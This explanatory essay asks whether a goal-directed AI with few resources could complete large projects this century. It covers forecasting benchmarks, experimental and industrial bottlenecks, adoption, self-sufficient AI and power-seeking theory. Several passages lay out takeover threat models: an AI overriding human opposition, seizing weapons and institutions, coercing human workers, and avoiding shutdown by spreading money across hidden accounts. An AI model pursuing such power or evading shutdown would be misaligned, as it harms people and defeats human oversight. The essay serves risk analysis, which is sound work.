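In a contest, an AI also only has to predict better than its rivals, not predict well. An AI that wins 55% of its even-money bets has little advantage on a single bet, but it comes out ahead about 82% of the time over 100 independent bets and about 99.9% of the time over 1,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds. The advantage disappears where nobody can do better than chance. It also matters little when everything depends on one bet, or when the rival can survive losing many more bets than the AI can.

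Barak and Edelman also argue that long-range planners would be hard to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and every step carries some risk of a fatal mistake, success becomes exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. With a 10% risk per step, only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts succeed, which leaves the system little to learn from. With a 1% risk, about 60% succeed, so the problem is much milder for a developer who starts with a model that is already competent.

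### How well do AI systems forecast world events?

Several tests now compare AI systems with the best human forecasters at predicting future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compared a team of the best AI systems with a team of its professional forecasters. The professionals led in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on a scale where zero is a tie. Only the 8.9-point lead could plausibly be due to chance.

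The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them in mid-2027.

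The gap on ForecastBench closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best one, from a company called Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by this much through luck. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. (Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none.)

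Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

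On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the seasonal forecasting tournament, which is open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that builds such systems, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Even so, AI systems have clearly gone from well behind the best people to roughly level with them in little more than a year.

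It is less clear whether there is much room above that level. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters could do well on these by copying the current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how many did better. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain, given so many attempts. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came closest. We would expect this result if little predictable structure were left to find, but also if AI systems had only just reached the human level and were still improving.

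Some people do make money with AI forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is relevant to a system that starts with few resources because $35 is a very small stake. But a person was placing the bets, and the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it probably involved a good deal of luck. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% since June on $100,000.

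All of these results concern short-range questions. Good Judgment observed in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest horizons. AI systems will also forecast much further ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It answered 7% within five minutes, but nobody will be able to score that forecast for years.

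A planner also needs to predict what would happen under each action it could take, which is a different skill from ordinary forecasting. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Experts still thought in 2026 that AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expected it to improve gradually.

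## How much do experiments, construction and adoption slow a fast thinker?

An AI that predicted events well would still have to wait for cells to grow, builders to finish a factory and customers to decide whether to buy. The objector claims that these waits are so long that a system starting with few resources could not finish a large project before 2100, however fast it thought. Whether that is right depends on how much of the project is waiting and how much of the waiting is unavoidable.

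### What faster thinking can save

A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose faster thinking can accelerate a share p of the work, and does so by a factor of k, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

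If 20% of a 50-year research programme is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, p is 0.8. A team that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 14 years, and a team that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in 10.4. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the programme takes 10 years. Going from ten to a hundred times as fast therefore saves more than three years, while any further speedup saves less than five months.

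How much time faster thinking saves depends heavily on how much of the work is waiting that can't be shortened. Unlimited thinking speed would cut a 50-year programme to one year if 2% of it were such waiting, but only to 45 years if 90% were. About 74 years of the century remain, so waiting alone would prevent an AI from finishing a project this century only if the project required more than 74 years of it.

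It is also hard to tell how much waiting is unavoidable. Researchers wait for grants, deliveries, replies from colleagues and cells to divide, and only the cell division can't be sped up. A fast thinker could also wait for several things at once, choose a shorter experiment, or find a way to do without the experiment. The share of time that today's projects spend waiting therefore probably overstates the share that a much better planner would spend.

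### Experiments

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to estimate how far the physical world would hold back a very capable AI. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He doesn't expect it to transform the world in days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. He lists five things that would limit it:

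- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until somebody builds a bigger accelerator.
- Intrinsic complexity, including chaos.
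- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down many technologies that work.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Amodei then applies this list to biology, where he used to work. He thinks more than half of the progress there comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

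He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years' progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds of trial and error. If very fast thinking speeds up biology only tenfold, the bottleneck formula implies that about a tenth of the time biologists now need is waiting that can't be shortened.

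Nobody has measured that share, and Amodei calls his figures guesses. He also has an interest in the answer, since his company sells AI. CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that could have come earlier if somebody had thought of it, but he picked it from among the successes. Many other ideas probably looked as clever but failed in the laboratory, and faster thinking would have helped less with those. However, a reader in an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought his limits were too firm, and doubted anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks.

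Clinical trials are the slowest experiments in medicine. Amodei points out that they take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs varies with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that helps half as much needs about four times as many patients. Trials go much faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. Amodei thinks overall progress could still be very rapid if each drug took about a year. But a drug against ageing may take decades to show its full effect, and its trial would take just as long unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the result.

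### A model of the search for discoveries

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a simple mathematical model of how much intelligence speeds up research. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent looks for discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Most hypotheses lead nowhere, some become testable only after earlier discoveries, and each kind of test takes the same time whoever runs it.

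Intelligence in this model is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

$$\pi(\beta)=\beta+(1-\beta)\,r$$

A more intelligent agent therefore reaches its next success faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

$$M=\frac{\beta_{high}+(1-\beta_{high})\,r}{\beta_{low}+(1-\beta_{low})\,r}$$

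Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The superintelligent agent is then 6.2 times as fast if one hypothesis in twenty is productive, but only 1.7 times as fast if half are, because guessing also works well. The speedup cannot exceed nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

The simulations measured how long each agent took to make every discovery it could. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical experiment took 100. In some runs, ten of the possible discoveries needed approval, which made their tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one.

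| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Agent that always picks the best hypothesis | Speed-up, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital tests with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical experiments | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical experiments with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

If a physical experiment took 100 days, the ordinary agent would need about 24 years and the superintelligent one 2.7 years. Even an agent that never chose badly would need 2.5 years, because it would still have to run about nine experiments in a row. No agent, however intelligent, could finish in less time than it takes to run the necessary experiments one after another.

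That minimum is the most useful result in the paper. The limit of nine is much less informative because it follows directly from giving the ordinary agent a β of 0.1, and nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. If the ordinary agent has a β of 0.009 instead, the limit is 100, and in the physical simulation the superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that the share of productive hypotheses stays fixed. In the simulations, that share changed as the agents used hypotheses up, which is one reason some of the measured speed-ups exceed 6.2. In real research, a good theory can rule out thousands of bad hypotheses at once or suggest a good one that nobody had thought of. Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption and accepts that a better instrument could make all later tests much faster, although someone would first have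 to build and check it. Luuk presents the model as an illustration of an argument, not as a measurement of real AI systems.

Luuk was also arguing against scenarios in which an AI gains overwhelming power within minutes or weeks. He concludes that important breakthroughs in the physical world take months to years, which is a strong argument against such a rapid takeover but a weak one against a takeover by 2060.

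### Can software stand in for laboratory skill?

So far, only one randomised trial has tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) studied 153 novices, some working with AI models and others without. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

That is about four people against five in groups of roughly equal size, so the trial found no sign of a benefit but could easily have missed a moderate one. It also tested beginners using models from mid-2025. Still, the result suggests that good written advice is a poor substitute for practice. An AI that hired experienced technicians would not have this problem, because they would already have the skill. Amodei assumes this arrangement, in which the AI designs the experiments and tells people or laboratory robots which ones to run, much as a professor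 directs graduate students.

### How far parallel trials and simulation help

Running trials in parallel saves a lot of time when they don't depend on each other. A team with 20 independent drug candidates and a one-year test for each can finish in one year instead of 20. If each candidate is an improvement on the last, the same 20 tests take 20 years however many laboratories the team has. Luuk makes this point in reply to someone suggesting parallel trials, and adds that running them on a large scale takes a lot of permission and equipment. The longest chain of experiments that each need the previous result therefore sets the minimum time.

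A fast thinker can also plan while it waits for results. During a ten-week experiment, a system working at a hundred times human speed could do about 19 years of human thinking about what to try next. The cells would still grow at the same rate, but the system might well need fewer experiments in sequence.

Simulation replaces some experiments. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, where measuring them had often taken months, and Amodei treats it as early evidence of what AI could do in biology. But AlphaFold learned from a very large number of shapes that researchers had already measured in the lab. Simulation helps much less where nobody has collected such data or where the system is chaotic.

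Most experimental programmes therefore seem likely to take years. A chain of ten experiments, each lasting between three months and a year, takes between two and a half and ten years. A programme could plausibly take decades if a single result takes decades to appear, or if an experiment needs a machine that doesn't exist. Luuk mentions the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. Much of that time went on designing, funding and building a powerful enough accelerator.

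Luuk's example of Archimedes comes closest to supporting a delay of centuries. Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebra, calculus, good records of the planets and the experiments on light that physicists did in the 1880s. That seems right, and filling those gaps took more than two thousand years. But for most of that time very few people did science, and those who did often had no access to each other's work, so hardly any of the wait was unavoidable. An AI would also start from today's knowledge.

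### Construction

Even if an AI knows exactly what to build, construction takes time. In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could make physical production grow far faster than it ever has. They describe three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, who become more productive because they have expert guidance at every step. Then robots take over the physical work, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with current technology. In the last stage, machines on a molecular scale might copy themselves in days or weeks. By comparison, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

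In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the same organisation (now called Coefficient Giving), has since calculated the second stage in more detail. He starts from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces every worker with robots and computers. Then he works out the fastest that such an economy could copy itself.

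The idea is easiest to see in an economy with a single product that serves as material, machine and robot all at once. If making one unit uses up a units of material, each unit of yearly output needs b units of equipment, and a share δ of the equipment wears out every year, then an economy that reinvests everything grows at the rate

$$g=\frac{1-a}{b}-\delta$$

With made-up values of a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.73 a year and output doubles in just over 11 months. With hundreds of products, the calculation also has to find the mix of industries that grows fastest. That mix has far more machinery and metal production, and far fewer restaurants, than today's economy.

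Economies don't grow this way now because new factories would have nobody to work in them. Binder estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they invest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce their own workers, it would pay to reinvest much more. A $30,000 robot working around the clock at a job that pays people $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

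His technical series tests how much the result depends on its assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) covers costs, delays and resources, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods change to suit robots.

| Assumption | Time for the robot economy to double | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About 1 year | Binder |
| Construction delays included | Well under 2 years | Binder |
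| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months | Binder |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Binder |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, equipment used no more intensively than now | Just over 2 years | *Part 1* |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months | *Part 3* |

Construction delays matter less than one might expect. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days. Builders add materials gradually, so the average piece of equipment or concrete sits idle for only about half the building time.

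These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of robots and heavy industry, and getting there takes longer. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

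### Would a robot economy really grow that fast?

Readers of the series questioned whether anyone could double the production of advanced computer chips every year. The industry is extremely complex and has long lead times, so extra money might not speed it up much. The author replied in *Part 1*'s discussion that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, and that starting more production lines earlier can make up for long lead times. But the author also admitted that a chip bottleneck might be hidden in one of the larger categories in the data. This is a serious reason to doubt the one-year doubling time, though an industry that doubled only every five years would still grow sixteenfold in 20 years.

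Ordinary shoppers probably wouldn't buy all these goods, since, as another reader pointed out, nobody wants a new car every other day. But governments in an arms race would keep buying for a long time, and so would an AI system that had its own uses for the factories.

Some objections suggest that Davidson and Hadshar's estimates are too low. They assumed that workers' ability follows a normal distribution, with few people far from the average. David Manheim, a researcher who commented on the work, thought that the best workers may be many times better than average, so expert guidance could achieve more than they supposed. Another reader saw no reason why robots could not copy themselves faster than living things do, since evolution did not select for the fastest possible design. Neither comment shows that such machines are possible, and nobody has built anything close to the molecular factories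 of the third stage. That stage's doubling time of days or weeks is far more speculative than the one-year figure for robots.

Robots might never be able to do some of the work. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is the bottleneck formula with p = 0.95 and k unlimited.

All these estimates also assume an AI that can already do any remote job a person can, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. He argues that such an AI could also run robots, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work since the 1940s. If such an AI existed, his estimate of a few years for each early doubling looks reasonable, and even if the true time were five times as long, it would still fall well within this century.

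However, he is describing a whole economy whose owners cooperate, and a newcomer would start with far less. Growing from $1 million worth of robots and machines to $1 trillion worth takes 20 doublings. That would take 20 years at one doubling a year, or 40 years at one every two years, not counting the time needed to acquire the first $1 million worth.

A newcomer doesn't have to build everything itself, though. Factories around the world already make parts to customers' designs and employ people who know how to use the machines. If a plan needs only what existing factories can produce, delivery may take weeks or months. Building a new plant will probably take one to several years, and building an industrial base that the system owns entirely will probably take decades. Centuries would be realistic only if the plan required enormous economic growth at today's pace. At one doubling every 19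 years, the world economy would grow only about fifteenfold by 2100.

### Adoption

A new technology has little effect until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will keep AI's effects gradual even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish three steps. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, illustrates them with an AI model for lawyers. Creating the model is invention, turning it into a useful research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Most recent progress in AI has been invention, and diffusion has hardly begun.

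In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Kapoor (2025), Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will come "over decades". The two explain their reasons more fully in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, and that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and a changed society, with many points where people can step in. They think this would hold even for an AI that improved itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it.

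The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter. This reply would be strong if it explained how the limits would disappear. A more capable system could probably persuade people faster and design products that require less adjustment by users, but customers would still have to agree to buy them, and the forecast alone doesn't show how much sooner they would.

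The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a slow start proves little, because effects that arrive gradually at first can speed up later. That is correct, but past technologies are still some evidence when there is little else to go on. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) questions the comparison with past technologies, arguing that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. If so, history is a less reliable guide, and adoption could as easily be slower than people expect as faster.

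Binder gives the most specific reason to expect fast adoption. He argues that an AI that can do a whole job is more like a newly arrived skilled worker than a new machine, because an employer can take it on without redesigning the business. By contrast, electric motors and computers delivered their full benefits only after firms had reorganised around them. He adds that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

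### What firms have done with AI so far

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures available in August 2026. If that pace of about six percentage points a year continued, every firm would use AI in about 13 years. This estimate is rough, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The survey also counts firms that use AI only a little, such as for drafting letters, as well as those that have reorganised around it.

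Finished work also doesn't rise in proportion to AI use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. If we treat the 180% increase as coding 2.8 times as fast, the bottleneck formula implies that coding makes up about 36% of the work in a release (p ≈ 0.36). Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, unless something also sped up the other 64% of the work.

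This calculation is rough, because more code is not the same as faster work and 180% was the largest effect. But it suggests that even in software, which needs no physical construction, most of the time goes on tasks other than writing code, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the work, and agreeing to publish it. Much of this is thinking too, and a more capable AI could take it over. The 64% therefore reflects how people use current tools, and it would shrink if firms let AI do the reviewing and deciding. Whether they do depends on trust and liability as much as on the AI's ability.

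Approvals can slow a fast thinker more than a slow one. In the digital setting of Luuk's simulation, they made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long, but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. The ordinary agent was already wasting most of its time on bad hypotheses, so a few long delays added relatively little. But the simulated agent could test only one thing at a time, and it put off the slow approvals until the end. A real applicant could submit every application it was ready for on the first day and do other work while it waited.

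Slow adoption matters more to a goal-directed AI when its plan needs more people. Narayanan and Kapoor write about society as a whole, where progress depends on what most institutions do. A system that sells software needs only a few customers and can start with the most willing. It could be earning within weeks, while most firms were still deciding whether to try AI. For a product that most firms have to adopt, ten to twenty years is a reasonable guess from the Census figures. Changes that require whole industries to reorganise could well take several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but nobody in this debate gives a good reason to expect centuries.

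### How the waits add up

A plan that needs new experiments, new factories and many customers is delayed by all three, though some of the delays overlap. These delays hardly matter to a system whose only goal is to support itself by working online, because it can test an idea in an afternoon. A system whose goal is to run a large manufacturing company would need at least several years to build plants and win customers, as people do.

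An AI that set out to override all human opposition could try to use existing weapons, money and institutions, or it could try to develop its own technology and industry. On the first route, the difficulty would be getting control of them, and waiting would delay the AI very little. Suppose, for illustration, that the second route took ten years of experiments, two years to build the first plants and 20 years of doubling its industry annually. The plan would take 32 years, so it would finish in 2067 if it began in 2035 but would run past the end of the century if it began in 2070.

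## How much would such a system need at the start, and who would supply it?

A system with a rented server needs very little at the start, because people already run the power stations, chip factories and networks it depends on. It would need far more to control a large share of the world's wealth, and it would need its own industrial economy to keep running if people disappeared. The objection about resources is therefore weak for some goals but strong for others.

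### What it needs at once and what can wait

| What the system needs | When it needs it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers to run on, with electricity | At once | A cloud company, or whoever set the system up |
| Access to networks | At once, for nearly any goal | The same |
| Money, or somebody who pays the bills | At once | An owner, customers or investors |
| Accounts and legal standing | As soon as it buys or sells anything | A person or company acting for it |
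| People or machines to do physical work | As soon as its plan involves physical objects | Contractors and existing factories |
| Its own repair crews for data centres and power lines | Only to survive without humans | Robots it controls |
| Its own chip production, from the mine onwards | Only to survive without humans | Robots it controls |
| Its own energy supply | Only to survive without humans | Robots it controls |

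A newcomer can rent, hire or borrow everything in the first five rows, but the hard part is paying for it. Suppose the system has $10,000 and its server costs $500 a month. Without income, it can run for 20 months. To keep its savings intact, it has to earn $6,000 a year, or 60% of what it owns. If it had $10 million, the same server would cost 0.06% of its wealth a year. Because fixed costs take up a larger share of a small budget, the system is in most danger of going broke before it has regular customers. If an owner pays the bills, the system avoids this problem but depends on the owner continuing to pay.

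### Carrying on without people

Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the most demanding case in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In this case, AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if everyone on Earth died at once. Just to keep running, the systems would have to operate robots that repaired and eventually replaced the power grid, the buildings and the chips. They could run some extra copies by making their own software more efficient. Further growth would require mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to find new sources of raw materials as old ones ran out, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

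In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expected AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they could because doing so is profitable, and she doubted that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the AI was good enough.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown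 a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Since it needed no major technical breakthrough, Lee suspects that repairs, staff and thin profit margins slowed it down.

He expects humanoid robots to have the same trouble. A robot that can do everything a person can is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. Much of the work that keeps an economy going is also spread across many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams.

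Lee also points out that a lot of industrial knowledge isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating a skilled technician's job is profitable. Cotra also thinks a system that learns quickly could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error, though it would do the job badly at first.

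They also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the control software is a bigger problem than the bodies. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands.

Some rough arithmetic suggests that Cotra's ten years is early. She believes manufacturers now make somewhere between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 100 million in total after about 13 years, even if today's designs were already good enough. They would reach a million in under seven years. So a lot depends on how many robots an AI economy would need, and nobody has worked that out. (Robot numbers wouldn't matter if very capable AI first designed tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Cotra mentions this route too,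 but it is as speculative as Davidson and Hadshar's molecular factories.)

Even Lee's median is 2076, so both forecasters think self-sufficient AI is more likely than not this century. But they are forecasting what a whole industry will build for its own reasons. A system that started with few resources would not have to build any of it, and might only have to wait and then get control of it.

Very few goals require an AI to be self-sufficient. Killing everyone does, because an AI that did so before it could manage without people would destroy itself. An AI that wanted only to be rich or powerful could keep relying on people, as every rich and powerful person does. Cotra accepts that AI systems might control the world while people still did important physical jobs for them.

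An AI could also depend on people only partly. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently do the work that keeps AI systems running. She imagines this number falling until a few thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces, do whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks this arrangement is possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would still take far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions. The number matters because it is hard to coerce or win over tens of millions of people in secret, and much easier with a few hundred.

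### Why resources help with most goals

A system can want money or computing power simply as a means to its other goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to state exactly when this is true in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He imagines an agent choosing between two situations, each of which lets it bring about certain lotteries (lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each). The agent picks the situation that offers the lottery it likes best. An onlooker knows nothing about the agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

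Suppose an agent can choose between two situations, and the first offers every lottery that the second does and some others. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the first. If the first situation lets the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wants, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even take a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power have roughly this effect, though he admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

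Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a simpler version. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent now and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it after it has acquired something. If every old plan is still available, then

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of plan $\pi$ by the agent's own standard, and sup means the highest value it can reach or get arbitrarily close to. An agent that gains more choices can ignore them, so they can't lower its highest expected value.

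This is true but implies very little. The two sides of the inequality may be equal, as when a system that has to write a one-page report acquires a second server. The inequality also assumes that acquiring new choices has no drawbacks and that the old ones keep their value, which is rarely true in practice. A system that steals a million dollars can spend the money but can no longer work unnoticed. And an AI that learned its behaviour in training may not use its new choices well, or at all.

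Tarsney found a deeper limit. Without knowing an agent's goals, we sometimes can't say which of two options gives it more power. In a case with ten possible outcomes, the first option might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should choose the first option, since the second leaves an 8% chance of the disaster, but an agent that only wants one prize should choose the second, since the first gives it only an 11% chance of the prize. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem, so there will always be choices for which the theory makes no prediction.

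The theory is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. A system with a rented server has no such chance and is surrounded by stronger parties. Tarsney says that in such a world seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off other good options, and that his results may be relatively uninformative there. So a system that starts small has a reason to take resources when they are easy and safe to get, but the theory doesn't give it a general reason to gamble what it already has. The theory also doesn't predict whether the system would succeed.

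### From ten thousand dollars to a trillion

If a system reinvests everything it has and grows at a steady rate g per year, the time it needs to get from a starting sum $W_0$ to a target W is

$$T=\frac{\ln(W/W_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Going from $10,000 to $1 trillion is a hundred-million-fold increase, or about 27 doublings.

| Growth per year | Years from $10,000 to $1 trillion | Years from $10 million to $1 trillion |
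|---|---|---|
| 7% | 272 | 170 |
| 30% | 70 | 44 |
| 100% | 27 | 17 |

A system that starts with $10 million rather than $10,000 needs 17 doublings to reach the target instead of 27. If both systems started in 2040 and grew at 7% a year, roughly the long-run return on shares, neither would reach it before 2100. If both doubled their money every year, both would reach it decades before then. The starting amount matters most at growth rates between these two. At 30% a year, the system with $10 million would reach the target in 2084, and the one with $10,000 would reach it in 2110.

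A system that began in 2035 with $10,000 would have to grow its money by about 33% a year for 65 years to own a trillion dollars by the end of the century. The objector is right that this would be very hard, but many goals need far less than a trillion dollars. At the same rate, the system would have $10 million after about 24 years, which is enough for many of them.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

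The formula assumes steady growth, but real returns vary. A trader who gains 60% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 10% a year but ends up with 4% less than they started with. Fast growth usually requires large bets, so a run of bad luck is most likely to interrupt the high growth rates that make a small start look promising.

A single disaster can also end the attempt. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a bank freezes the system's account, or that somebody discovers the system and shuts it down. Its chance of surviving 27 years is about 25%, and its chance of surviving 70 is less than 3%. The system could reduce this risk by dividing its money among many unconnected accounts. If it then lost 5% of its money each year instead of facing a 5% chance of losing everything, growth that would have taken 27 years would take 29. This works only if finding one account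 doesn't lead to the others.

Opportunities for fast growth also run out. The developer who made a fortune from $35 on a prediction market doubled the money almost 16 times in seven months. Nobody expects that pace to last, because a prediction market has only so much money in it and large bets move the price. If it did last, 19 more doublings would produce a trillion dollars in less than nine months. Suppose instead that a system doubles its money every year until it has $10 million, then grows it by 30% a year until it has $10 billion, and by 7% a year after that. It would reach $10 billion in about 36 years and a trillion dollars 68 years later.

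Rivals' wealth also grows, which matters little to a system that only wants to buy something but a lot to one that wants to overpower everyone else. If its opponents' wealth grows by 7% a year and its own by 30%, it needs about 95 years rather than 70 to increase its wealth a hundred-million-fold relative to theirs. And if Binder's robot economy arrives and doubles every year or so, its owners will benefit first, and a newcomer could double its money every year and still not gain on them.

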